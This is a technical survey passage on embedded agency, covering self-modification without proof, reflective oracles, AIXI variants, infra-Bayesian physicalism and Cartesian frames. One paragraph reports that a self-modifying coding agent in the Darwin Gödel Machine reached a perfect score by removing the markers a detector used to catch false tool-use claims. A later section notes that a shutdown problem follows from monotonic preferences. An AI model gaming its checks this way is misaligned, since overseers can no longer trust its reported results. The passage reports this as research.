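Replacing the idealised probabilities with a logical inductor doesn't work directly. UDT evaluates actions using the agent's starting beliefs, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation. A policy must also specify what the agent will do in each possible belief state, but a sentence describing all of an inductor's probabilities on a given day is far longer than any sentence it assigns a probability to that day.

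In unpublished work, Eisenstat proposed a modified inductor that also has sensible beliefs about these very long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions would support a version of UDT that tiles. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues did not think it was very good, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem.

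An unsigned draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to weaken the assumption behind the third step. If the agent underestimates the value of its own later choice by ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε, because the other steps don't enlarge the error. The draft then uses the theory of boundedly rational inductive agents to argue that the average error over many rounds goes to zero. This argument must either assume that the agent's decisions in different situations are statistically independent or require the agent to explore.

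The claim about ε is straightforward, but an average that goes to zero is a weak guarantee for self-modification. It allows the agent to strictly prefer a rewrite in infinitely many rounds, as long as those rounds become rare, and one such round is enough for a permanent rewrite. *Understanding Trust* includes a related warning that an agent can't learn how good a permanent modification is, because at any finite time it hasn't seen all the consequences.

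Some work on the proof-based version has continued. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) gets basic tiling by having an agent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. The agent then doesn't need to infer that a statement is true because it is provable. It still can't make that inference, though a person who believes the formal system is sound can. Payor traces the idea to a comment from thirteen years earlier.

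### Testing instead of proof

Meanwhile, engineers have built programs that rewrite themselves without any such theorem. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues dropped the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), arguing that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice.

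Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that controls how it works. An agent reads records of its own failed tasks, proposes a change to its code and produces a modified copy. The system tests the copy on programming problems. If the copy can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks later agents to modify. Weaker agents stay in the archive because their descendants may perform better. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a benchmark covering several programming languages.

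Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because nobody has to prove from the successor's design that it will behave well. Here, a failed copy only wasted some computing time in an isolated environment. The researchers kept the language model and the rule for selecting parents fixed, so the system could not rewrite all of itself.

A test, however, only measures what its designers thought to score. In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to reduce agents' false claims to have run tools. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the markers that the researchers' detector used to find those claims.

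## Induction from inside the world: reflective oracles and embedded versions of AIXI

Trusting a smarter successor is one version of the broader problem of predicting a world that contains reasoners as powerful as oneself. In naturalized induction, those reasoners include the agent itself. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, can't predict its equals or itself because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers.

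### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

Some uncomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. Three grades matter here:

- **Computable.** A program can calculate the quantity to any accuracy one asks for.
- **Lower semicomputable.** A program prints guesses that never fall and that converge to the quantity. Someone watching may learn that it is above 0.3, but may never be able to rule out that it is also above 0.4.
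- **Limit-computable.** A program prints guesses that converge to the quantity, but they can move in both directions, and nobody can tell how close the latest one is.

AIXI's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments. Solomonoff's predictor averages over lower semicomputable hypotheses and is lower semicomputable itself, so it belongs to the class it averages over. AIXI falls outside its class because it also has to choose actions. It must determine which of two actions has the higher expected reward, but it can only compute successive approximations of each reward, and which action looks better can keep changing from one approximation to the next.

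Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter found that AIXI isn't even limit-computable. A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable, but it isn't lower semicomputable, as AIXI's hypotheses must be. So no world that contains either agent is among those hypotheses, and two AIXI agents that interact aren't guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a similar problem in game theory, in which players play the same game repeatedly and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They proved that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

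The condition is easy to meet only for very small sets of strategies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in their set cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The set also includes a strategy with no fixed round, which starts defecting only after the opponent does. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set, so if two players expect such strategies and play their best replies, their expectations are correct. But if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set.

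Adding the missing reply to the set doesn't help, because the other player's beliefs then change and its new best reply may also fall outside the set. The solution requires a large set that already contains the best replies to itself, and game theorists had proved in several theorems that no such set can have certain properties.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which break this circle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute. A reflective oracle answers questions even about programs that consult it, which ordinary oracles don't do.

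A question to the oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. T can toss coins and can consult the oracle. The oracle follows two rules:

1. If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
2. If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers "no".

In all other cases it may give either answer, or choose between them at random. One such case is when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p. Others can arise when T might run forever without output. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer "yes" when p is below 0.3 and "no" when p is above 0.5, and it may give either answer in between.

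An oracle that always gives a definite answer will be wrong about a program that queries it about the program's own output and then does the opposite. Let T be a program that queries the oracle on whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

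- If 1 − q is greater than 1/2, rule 1 requires a certain "yes", so q = 1. But then 1 − q is 0, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is less than 1/2, T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1/2. Rule 2 requires a certain "no", so q = 0. But then 1 − q is 1, which is also a contradiction.

So q must be exactly 1/2. The oracle answers at random, T outputs 0 and 1 equally often, and neither rule applies. If T's query uses a threshold of 0.9 instead, the same reasoning shows that the oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.1 and T outputs 1 with probability 0.9. The probabilistic logic of 2013 avoids its own self-referential paradox in a similar way.

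### Building the oracle step by step

The original proof that reflective oracles exist doesn't show how to construct one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein gave a construction that numbers all possible questions and searches for an oracle in stages. At stage k, it considers tables that assign each of the first k questions a probability of answering "yes", rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). For each table, it runs the programs in those questions for k steps each, using the table whenever a program consults the oracle, and checks whether the table breaks either rule.

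If a table passes, the search moves on to stage k + 1, where it refines the old answers slightly and adds a new one. If no extension of the table passes, the search backtracks and tries another table. The search never runs out of tables, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives a table that passes at every stage. Since each stage has only finitely many tables, the search returns to any given stage only finitely often. Each answer therefore converges, and the limiting answers form a reflective oracle.

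This makes the oracle limit-computable. Leike and colleagues compare the search to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. With enough time the answer will be close to correct, but there is no way to know how much time is enough. The search is also too slow to be practical. At stage ten there are already about 10³⁰ possible tables, though the search need not visit them all.

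The random answers prevent a reflective oracle from being used to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. If it could decide this, a program could calculate the oracle's answer about itself instead of asking for it, and then do the opposite without any randomness, so no answer would satisfy both rules.

### Reflective AIXI and the grain of truth

In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used such an oracle to define a version of AIXI now known as reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can simulate, including every computable environment. The weighted average of these hypotheses is also one of them, as in Solomonoff induction.

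This time, so is the agent. Suppose it has to choose between actions A and B, whose expected discounted rewards V(A) and V(B) lie between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(A) − V(B) + 1) / 2.

The program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when A is better. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.4, for example, the probability is 0.65. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than 1/2, and takes A if the answer is "yes". If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. The oracle makes the comparison that AIXI could not. A program with the oracle can also simulate an environment containing one or more of these agents, so each agent has a grain of truth about the others.

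Leike and colleagues proved that when the agents know the rules of their environment, some strategies computable with the oracle form a Nash equilibrium, even though each agent's best strategy depends on everyone else's.

A grain of truth isn't enough when the agents must also learn the rules. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. But each may have a prior under which deviating from its own pattern probably brings zero reward forever, so neither deviates or discovers its mistake.

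Thompson sampling avoids this trap. An agent that uses it picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. The randomness makes the agent explore. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this, for any margin ε, the probability that a given agent could gain ε or more by changing its strategy goes to zero. The result covers every computable environment with finitely many agents.

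Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, revised this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They report that the 2016 paper neither stated nor proved a solution to the problem Kalai and Lehrer posed entirely correctly, because it concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. The new paper proves that ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium.

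Some games, including matching pennies, have no equilibrium unless the players randomise, but a Bayesian player has no reason of its own to do so. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that the randomness can come from the oracle, which can answer at random when two actions are equally good.

Wyeth and colleagues also filled a gap in Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts both its environment and its own behaviour. At each turn it picks the action that would work out best if it then behaved as predicted. As it learns that it chooses this way, its predictions come to include its future choices, and under certain assumptions it eventually acts as well as AIXI. One assumption is that the policies it considers include the one it actually follows. Catt and colleagues had not shown how to meet this assumption, and Wyeth and colleagues did so with reflective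 oracles.

### Joint AIXI: predicting one's own actions without an oracle

A simpler way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it use Solomonoff induction to predict a single sequence in which its actions and observations alternate. Its hypotheses then have to explain its actions as well as its observations. Researchers had generally assumed that this wouldn't work. In a forum post announcing the results, Wyeth (2025) wrote that he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and hadn't found one.

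Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, called this agent joint AIXI and studied it in a very easy environment. On each turn the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Ordinary AIXI has "the environment copies my action" among its hypotheses and soon learns to rely on it. They showed that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns to rely on it, and the probability it assigns to the copied digit drops noticeably below 1 infinitely often.

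The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence ends, not to the wrong digit. Solomonoff's method allows for this because many of the programs that serve as hypotheses eventually stop producing output. Normalising the predictor shares that probability among the possible next digits in proportion to their existing probabilities. If the predictor gives 0.6 to the copied digit, 0.001 to the other digit and 0.399 to no further output, the copied digit's normalised probability is 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998.

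Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalised predictor learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions are taken, provided the interaction never ends. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but this remains an open problem.

The negative result is limited because it assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. The harmful action sequences are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one if it chose its own actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary environments.

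Reflective AIXI doesn't have this difficulty, since its own behaviour is among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and "perhaps underappreciated" approach to embeddedness. Some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which gives a procedure for approximating reflective AIXI. This is a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider the agent's unlimited computing power a serious limitation, and they find it unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent that can already compute everything it needs has little to gain from a faster successor, so the theory gives no direct help with Vingean reflection.

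### Universes in place of environments

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mainly at Google, develops the most extensive theory of this kind. It focuses on agents that learn alongside other learning agents. The past is a poor guide to the future in this setting because every agent's behaviour keeps changing. Each agent has to predict how the others will change while they are trying to predict its behaviour.

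Their agents form beliefs about universes. A universe is a probability distribution over whole histories of actions and observations, so it describes the agent as well as everything around it. Each universe λ has a prior weight, and the agent revises the weights after every observation, as AIXI does. It also revises them after every action of its own, because universes that made the action likely gain weight. Its forecast for the next observation e, after history h and action a, is

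ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a),

where w(λ | h, a) is the weight of λ once the agent has taken the action into account. In AIXI's corresponding formula, the weights depend on past observations but not on what the choice of a reveals about the agent.

A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the agent thinks two universes are equally likely. In one, both players are the cooperative type, and each independently cooperates with probability 0.9. In the other, each cooperates with probability 0.1.

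An agent that doesn't treat its action as evidence expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.5, so defecting is worth 2 and cooperating is worth 1. An embedded agent treats cooperating as evidence that it lives in the cooperative universe, and raises that universe's weight to 0.9. The other player's chance of cooperating is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so cooperating is worth 1.64. If the embedded agent defects, that chance falls to 0.18, and defecting is worth 1.36. The embedded agent therefore cooperates, even though its action doesn't affect the other player's.

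This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues chose partly because it allows this kind of cooperation. Their other reason was that current AI models also predict using conditional probabilities and aren't easily adapted to the interventions that causal decision theory requires.

The two theories give different answers only when the agent's beliefs about itself and about its surroundings are coupled. Meulemans and colleagues measure the coupling with the logarithm of

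w(universe) / (w(agent part) · w(environment part)).

If a universe has weight 0.2 and its agent and environment parts have total weights of 0.4 and 0.25, the ratio of the first weight to the product of the other two is 2, so the two parts share one bit of information. If this ratio is 1 for every universe, an agent that plans optimally behaves like a traditional one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff-style prior over universes always couples agent and environment to some degree, because a universe whose parts resemble one another takes fewer bits to describe.

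They also study agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and use their self-predictions for everything after that, as Self-AIXI does. An agent that plans k steps ahead learns to predict that it does so. Planning k steps on top of that prediction amounts to planning 2k steps, which the agent then learns to predict in turn, and so on. Given further assumptions about the agent's beliefs, its behaviour approaches that of an agent with unlimited foresight.

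If the true universe has positive prior weight, the agent's predictions of both its observations and its own actions converge to the true probabilities. This condition is harder to guarantee than in Solomonoff's theory because the prior helps determine the agent's behaviour, which is part of the universe. Changing the prior therefore changes the universe that the prior has to include. Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition in two ways, by extending reflective oracles to universes and by introducing the reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor. They prove that such an inductor exists.

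### How twins learn to cooperate

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated version in which the agents are identical but don't know it, and each cares only about the current round. Each agent's prior assigns some probability α to the other player being a twin, and the rest to the other player's strategy being drawn independently from the same pool as its own.

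With the payoffs above, cooperating with a twin brings 2 instead of 1. Against an unrelated player, defecting brings 1 more than cooperating, whatever that player does. The agent should therefore cooperate once the probability that it faces a twin is above 1/2.

Suppose α is 0.1 and an unrelated player would defect in all of the first k rounds of mutual defection with probability 0.05 + 0.95/2^k. Both agents begin by defecting, and each matching move is evidence that they are twins.

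| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that an unrelated player would have matched every move | Probability of a twin | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 | defect |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.175 | defect |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.279 | defect |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.397 | defect |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on, since each further matching move makes it more likely that the opponent is a twin. If α were below about 0.048, they would defect forever, because strategies that always defect against a defector make up 5% of the pool and no amount of mutual defection would distinguish a twin from one of those.

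The result therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This holds for individual universes, but α is the total weight of all universes with twins, and there are many more universes without them. If each agent takes 50 bits, a universe with two different agents has only 2^(−50) times the weight of one with twins, but there may be up to 2^50 candidates for the second agent, so the two totals could be similar. "Always defect" is also very simple and would get substantial weight. Whether twins cooperate under a Solomonoff-style prior could depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

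### Equilibria among embedded agents

Cooperation in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma can't be a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting if the other's move stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium by the weaker conditions that each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, and that those beliefs assign the correct probabilities to the histories the agents' policies actually produce.

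Their main convergence theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which players see one another's moves and know their own payoffs. It assumes that each agent's prior gives positive weight to the true universe, and that each agent always gives positive probability to every history and to each of its own actions. Then for every ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents' beliefs are within ε of the truth and their play meets the conditions. In more general environments, where agents have different information and must also learn about rewards, the guarantee is weaker and allows for correlations between the agents' private histories.

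The ban on zero probabilities addresses the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent certain of its action can't determine what another action would lead to. But the agents may become certain in the limit, so the exact definition needs a rule for actions with probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues treat the final belief as the limit of less certain ones. For two cooperating agents, they take a belief that gives probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection, and let ε shrink to zero. At every stage, the conditional probability that one agent defects given that the other does is 1, so cooperation remains the best choice.

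However, a different sequence of beliefs has the same limit. Suppose the agent assigns probability ε to the case where it defects alone. Then, conditional on defecting, it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 1, so it should defect. Once both agents have settled on cooperation, nothing they observe can show which belief about defection is correct. Both beliefs satisfy the definition of a subjective equilibrium, but the agent should cooperate under one and defect under the other.

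Meulemans and colleagues also define a plain embedded equilibrium, in which all agents evaluate untaken actions using the same probability distribution over the universes considered possible. This distribution might come from nature, for instance through kinship between animals, or from a designer who requires an AI to play against copies of itself. Sharing a distribution makes the verdict on cooperation consistent, but someone outside the theory has to choose the distribution. Embedded agents converge to such equilibria only under additional conditions.

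### Measured against the questions of 2014

Soares and Fallenstein asked four questions about naturalized induction, and the work on reflective oracles and embedded agents answers them to different degrees.

| Question | What the results supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What is the induction problem? | Predicting a single history that includes the agent's actions, with the agent itself among the hypotheses | An account of why certain events in the world count as the agent's actions and observations |
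| Which worlds contain the agent? | Classes of hypotheses that include worlds with agents of this kind | A test that finds the agent in a world described without reference to it |
| What is a simplicity prior over them? | A Solomonoff-style prior over universes that doesn't rule out the agent's own existence | A reason to prefer one programming language when the choice affects behaviour |
| How is the agent scored? | Accuracy of prediction, and total discounted reward | A score that still makes sense if the world changes the agent's memory or its sensors |

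The first and third questions have the strongest answers. Soares had shown that Solomonoff-style inductors, limited or unlimited, leave their own world out of their hypotheses. Reflective oracles solve the unlimited case by letting the agent and the programs that describe its world consult the same oracle. Soares expected any solution to be uncomputable, so this is real progress by the agenda's own standard. It also did not require the theory of logical uncertainty that Soares and Fallenstein thought necessary even to state the problem formally.

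The problem is still open for agents with limited computing power. A real machine could only approximate reflective AIXI. A world containing that machine is computable, so the ideal version could predict it, but the machine would not have time to run hypotheses that need as much computation as its own calculations. It would need beliefs about computations it can't finish, and neither reflective AIXI nor the work of Meulemans and colleagues on embedded Bayesian agents includes an account of such beliefs.

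The agents must also share one oracle. Two reflective oracles can give different answers where the rules don't fix the answer, and those differences can determine which of several equilibria the agents play. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a solution that is common knowledge among the players. The theory doesn't explain how separately built agents would come to agree on an oracle.

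Research on these idealised agents has continued with Wyeth's July 2025 essay on "unbounded embedded agency" and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which cites both the essay and the 2014 agenda.

The other remaining assumption is a fixed action channel. Demski and Garrabrant objected that traditional models treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. The Google theory puts both into one universe, but every hypothesis is still a sequence with separate places reserved for actions and observations. When the agent plans with full foresight, it ignores its predictions about itself and assumes it can freely choose what goes in the action places. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead does use those predictions, so it could in principle foresee that damage would change its behaviour.

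Neither kind of agent can handle Soares's Heating Up game, where too much thinking destroys the prizes, because the theory treats all thinking as finished before the agent acts.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had removed the channel altogether in 2012. In their most extreme model, the world is a computation and the agent is a collection of bits on the computer's tape. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The model includes worlds that can overwrite the agent, but it gives the agent no way to work out which bits on the tape make it up.

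## Locating the agent in its world: infra-Bayesian physicalism and Cartesian frames

Two other lines of work drop the single fixed boundary between agent and environment but, unlike Orseau and Ring's model, can still pick out the agent. Infra-Bayesian physicalism locates an agent wherever the physical world runs the agent's program. Cartesian frames, and the finite factored sets that followed them, describe the many ways of dividing one world into an agent and an environment.

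### What a fixed boundary costs

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) offers a formal theory of naturalized induction. Kosoy and Appel's main complaint about AIXI is that its hypotheses need a "bridge rule" in addition to the laws of physics. Those laws don't single out any observer, so to predict what an agent's camera will record, a hypothesis must also specify where the agent is and how physical states turn into pixels. Kosoy and Appel think this rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do.

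One result is that AIXI assigns too much probability to strange hypotheses. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. The hypothesis "physics works as usual until every pixel goes black, and then everything changes" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics with a bridge rule, because the bridge rule already defines the pixels. The same exception would be very long in a description that gives the camera no special status.

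AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't treat evolution's explanation of how agents like it arose as evidence for evolution.

Kosoy and Appel argue that complexity can hinder practical learning methods far more than it hinders Solomonoff induction, which learns a thousand-bit rule after only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. An agent that has to guess an n-bit password, for example, needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts.

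### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Appel from 2020, extends her incomplete models from forecasting to decisions. It is meant for agents that can't hold a complete description of their world. An agent's belief is again a convex set of probability distributions, none of which counts as more likely than another. The agent chooses the action that minimizes the worst expected loss over the set.

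Suppose an agent knows only that the next bit will be 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. Its chance of losing is at most 0.6 if it bets on 1 but could be 0.7 if it bets on 0, so it bets on 1. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, places the sets of probability distributions used in this kind of reasoning in the older field of imprecise probability, as a generalisation of that field's credal sets.

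The formal definition also allows the weights in a distribution to add up to less than 1, so the agent can discard some outcomes without rescaling the rest when it compares policies.

### Which computations the universe runs

A physicalist hypothesis covers both physics and mathematics. It has a set Φ of possible physical states and a set Γ of "computational universes", each a complete list of what every program outputs. Only one list is correct, but the agent doesn't know which. The hypothesis is an infra-Bayesian belief about pairs of one list and one physical state. Different hypotheses can describe physics in different terms.

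The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, a set α of lists that the physical world doesn't distinguish between. If every list in α gives the same output for a program, the universe runs that program. If the outputs differ, nothing physical depends on the answer. For instance, the universe has computed 7 × 9 if anyone has worked it out on a calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

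Two conditions determine which sets α are allowed:

1. The correct list is in α.
2. Replace the list in any or all of the outcomes with another list, leave the physical states alone, and discard any outcome whose new list isn't in its α. The resulting distribution must still belong to the original belief.

In a small example, one program outputs 0 or 1, and there are two possible physical worlds, one with a lamp off and one with it on. The agent has no opinion about what the program outputs, but it has a hypothesis about how the lamp depends on the output.

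| Hypothesis | Chance the lamp is on if the output is 0 | Chance the lamp is on if the output is 1 | Greatest chance that the program doesn't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp displays the output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The lamp is unconnected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The lamp displays it unreliably | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Suppose the lamp displays the output, the output is 0 and the lamp is off. If the program weren't running, α would contain both lists, and replacing 0 with 1 would give an output of 1 with the lamp off. The hypothesis rules that out, so the program must be running. If the lamp is unconnected, the hypothesis doesn't restrict what the replacement changes, so the program need not be running.

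Whatever the program outputs, the unreliable lamp is on at least 20% of the time and off at least 10% of the time, so in 30% of cases the lamp might have nothing to do with the program. In general, the greatest chance that the program doesn't run is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states. With only two states, that distance is the difference between the two chances that the lamp is on, here 0.9 − 0.2.

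This only works if beliefs are sets. If the agent gave the output 0 a probability of exactly 1/2, replacing every 0 with 1 would make 1 certain, which contradicts that belief. The transform would then imply that the program was running even if the lamp was unconnected. Kosoy explained to a reader that with ordinary probabilities, more or less every program is always running.

It also follows that the universe runs any computation whose answer the agent already knows, which seems to make a fact about the universe depend on the agent's knowledge. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is physical, so once it knows an answer, the physical world contains that answer. They leave open whether this makes it fully objective which computations the universe runs.

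### Choosing policies and stating goals

One of the programs is the agent's own source code, G, which takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. A history is real if the universe runs G on every earlier stage of it. A hypothesis can therefore contain any number of copies of the agent, including none, without a bridge rule to specify where they are.

To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the outcomes in which G does what the policy prescribes on real histories, and finds the worst expected loss among them. This works only if the agent is completely uncertain about its own actions. Otherwise, discarding the outcomes that don't fit a policy might leave almost none, which would make the policy's loss look close to zero.

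This gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem if taking the $10 has a loss of 0 and taking the $5 has a loss of 1/2. The agent's belief includes distributions in which it takes the $10 and others in which it takes the $5, so it can compare the two actions and take the $10. But the theory assumes that the agent is uncertain about its own actions, and doesn't explain how an agent that can analyse its own code would stay uncertain.

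The agent's goals are about computations. Its loss depends on the correct list of outputs and on α, which together determine which computations the universe runs and what they output. A selfish agent assigns losses to runs of its own code. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and it counts a diamond as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. The goal doesn't have to change if the agent discovers that its world consists of quantum fields.

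Kosoy and Appel proved that a policy has the same loss in their theory as in the ordinary theory if there is a clean boundary between agent and environment and nothing simulates the agent in situations that never occur. If something does run such simulations, a selfish physicalist agent expects to experience them too.

### The monotonicity difficulty

The lamp table shows the greatest chance that the program doesn't run because the transform sets no lower limit on that chance. Any program might be running somewhere, since a closer look could reveal small details of the world that depend on the program. An agent that prepares for the worst must therefore assume that a program is running whenever that would be bad.

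As a result, the theory can represent only preferences under which running more computations never makes things worse. Kosoy illustrated this with an agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose the agent hates the red room, likes the green room, and would rather experience nothing than the red room. The theory replaces the agent's intended loss in each case with the largest intended loss among all cases in which at least the same experiences occur.

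| Experiences that occur | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red room only | 10 | 10 |
| Green room only | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

The agent can no longer prefer nothing to the red room. For any selfish agent of this kind, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad. Kosoy and Appel noted that this is a problem for getting such an agent to shut down. If the agent cares about the wider world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to it, and creating another, separate world is never bad, however miserable that world is. People don't think this way, since they can imagine worlds worse than nothing.

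Kosoy and Appel suggested four responses. The first, which they found most plausible, is that perfect physicalists must have such preferences and people are not perfect physicalists. The second is that something is wrong with the theory. The third is that an agent can never be sure what death is like, so it always gives some probability to an afterlife and ranks death above the worst outcome. The fourth is to accept the strange preferences as correct.

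They also argued that the practical damage might be small, because an AI that took on a person's goals in this distorted form would go wrong when it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, and by then something must already have gone terribly wrong. But they admitted that an AI serving several people might create separate worlds for them, and that one person's world might contain atrocities against a copy of another. About a year later, Kosoy still called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory. She had made little progress on the theory's open problems but had found no new ones.

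*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the restriction with a "conservative" bridge transform, under which a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis requires it to. In the lamp example, the transform takes the greatest chance that the program doesn't run as the actual chance, so the program displayed by the unreliable lamp runs with probability 0.7. An agent can then prefer that a computation not happen.

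The drawback is that learning more can add possibilities as well as remove them. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a program's output or its connection to physics. The conservative transform still implies that there is no connection. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, a possibility it had ruled out.

Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar escape in 2021. They were reluctant to use it because it would have this effect, and they expected it to interfere with learning. It is hard to tell whether it does, because the theory has no account of learning yet, which Ogren calls the biggest remaining hole. The theory still lacks regret bounds, which are limits on how much an agent loses while it learns.

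### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, developed a different approach in 2020. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he objected that traditional models treat the agent and the environment as basic and allow only one way of dividing the world into variables. In his theory, one adds a boundary between agent and environment to a set of possible worlds, and the same set can have many such boundaries.

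*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of states of the environment, and a · e is the world that results when the agent chooses a in state e. A small frame can be written as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. In the paper's example, a driver chooses a road, and each entry in the table is a number for how much she likes the outcome.

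| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

We can use the table to define what an agent can control. The driver can ensure an outcome of 5 by taking the highway and prevent it by taking the country road, so she controls whether it happens. Before she discovered the country road, she could ensure a 5 but couldn't prevent it, since the seaside road also gives a 5 in cloudy weather.

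Frames can also describe the same decision in less detail. The driver is late only if she takes the seaside road in the rain. If the frame records only whether she is late, the columns for cloud and sun become identical, as do the rows for the highway and the country road, and the theory merges these duplicates.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | late | on time |
| Highway or country road | on time | on time |

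At this level of description, the country road adds nothing to her options.

A map from one frame, (A, E, ·), to another, (B, F, ⋆), is a pair of functions. The function g sends each option a of the first agent to an option of the second, and h sends each state f of the second environment to a state of the first, such that a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a and f. Garrabrant and colleagues use these maps to define when one agent is a part, or subagent, of another. For example, a company can be the agent in one frame and its sales department the agent in another, where the rest of the company belongs to the environment. A person who has made a commitment has fewer options than before, and is likewise a subagent of the person they were before the commitment.

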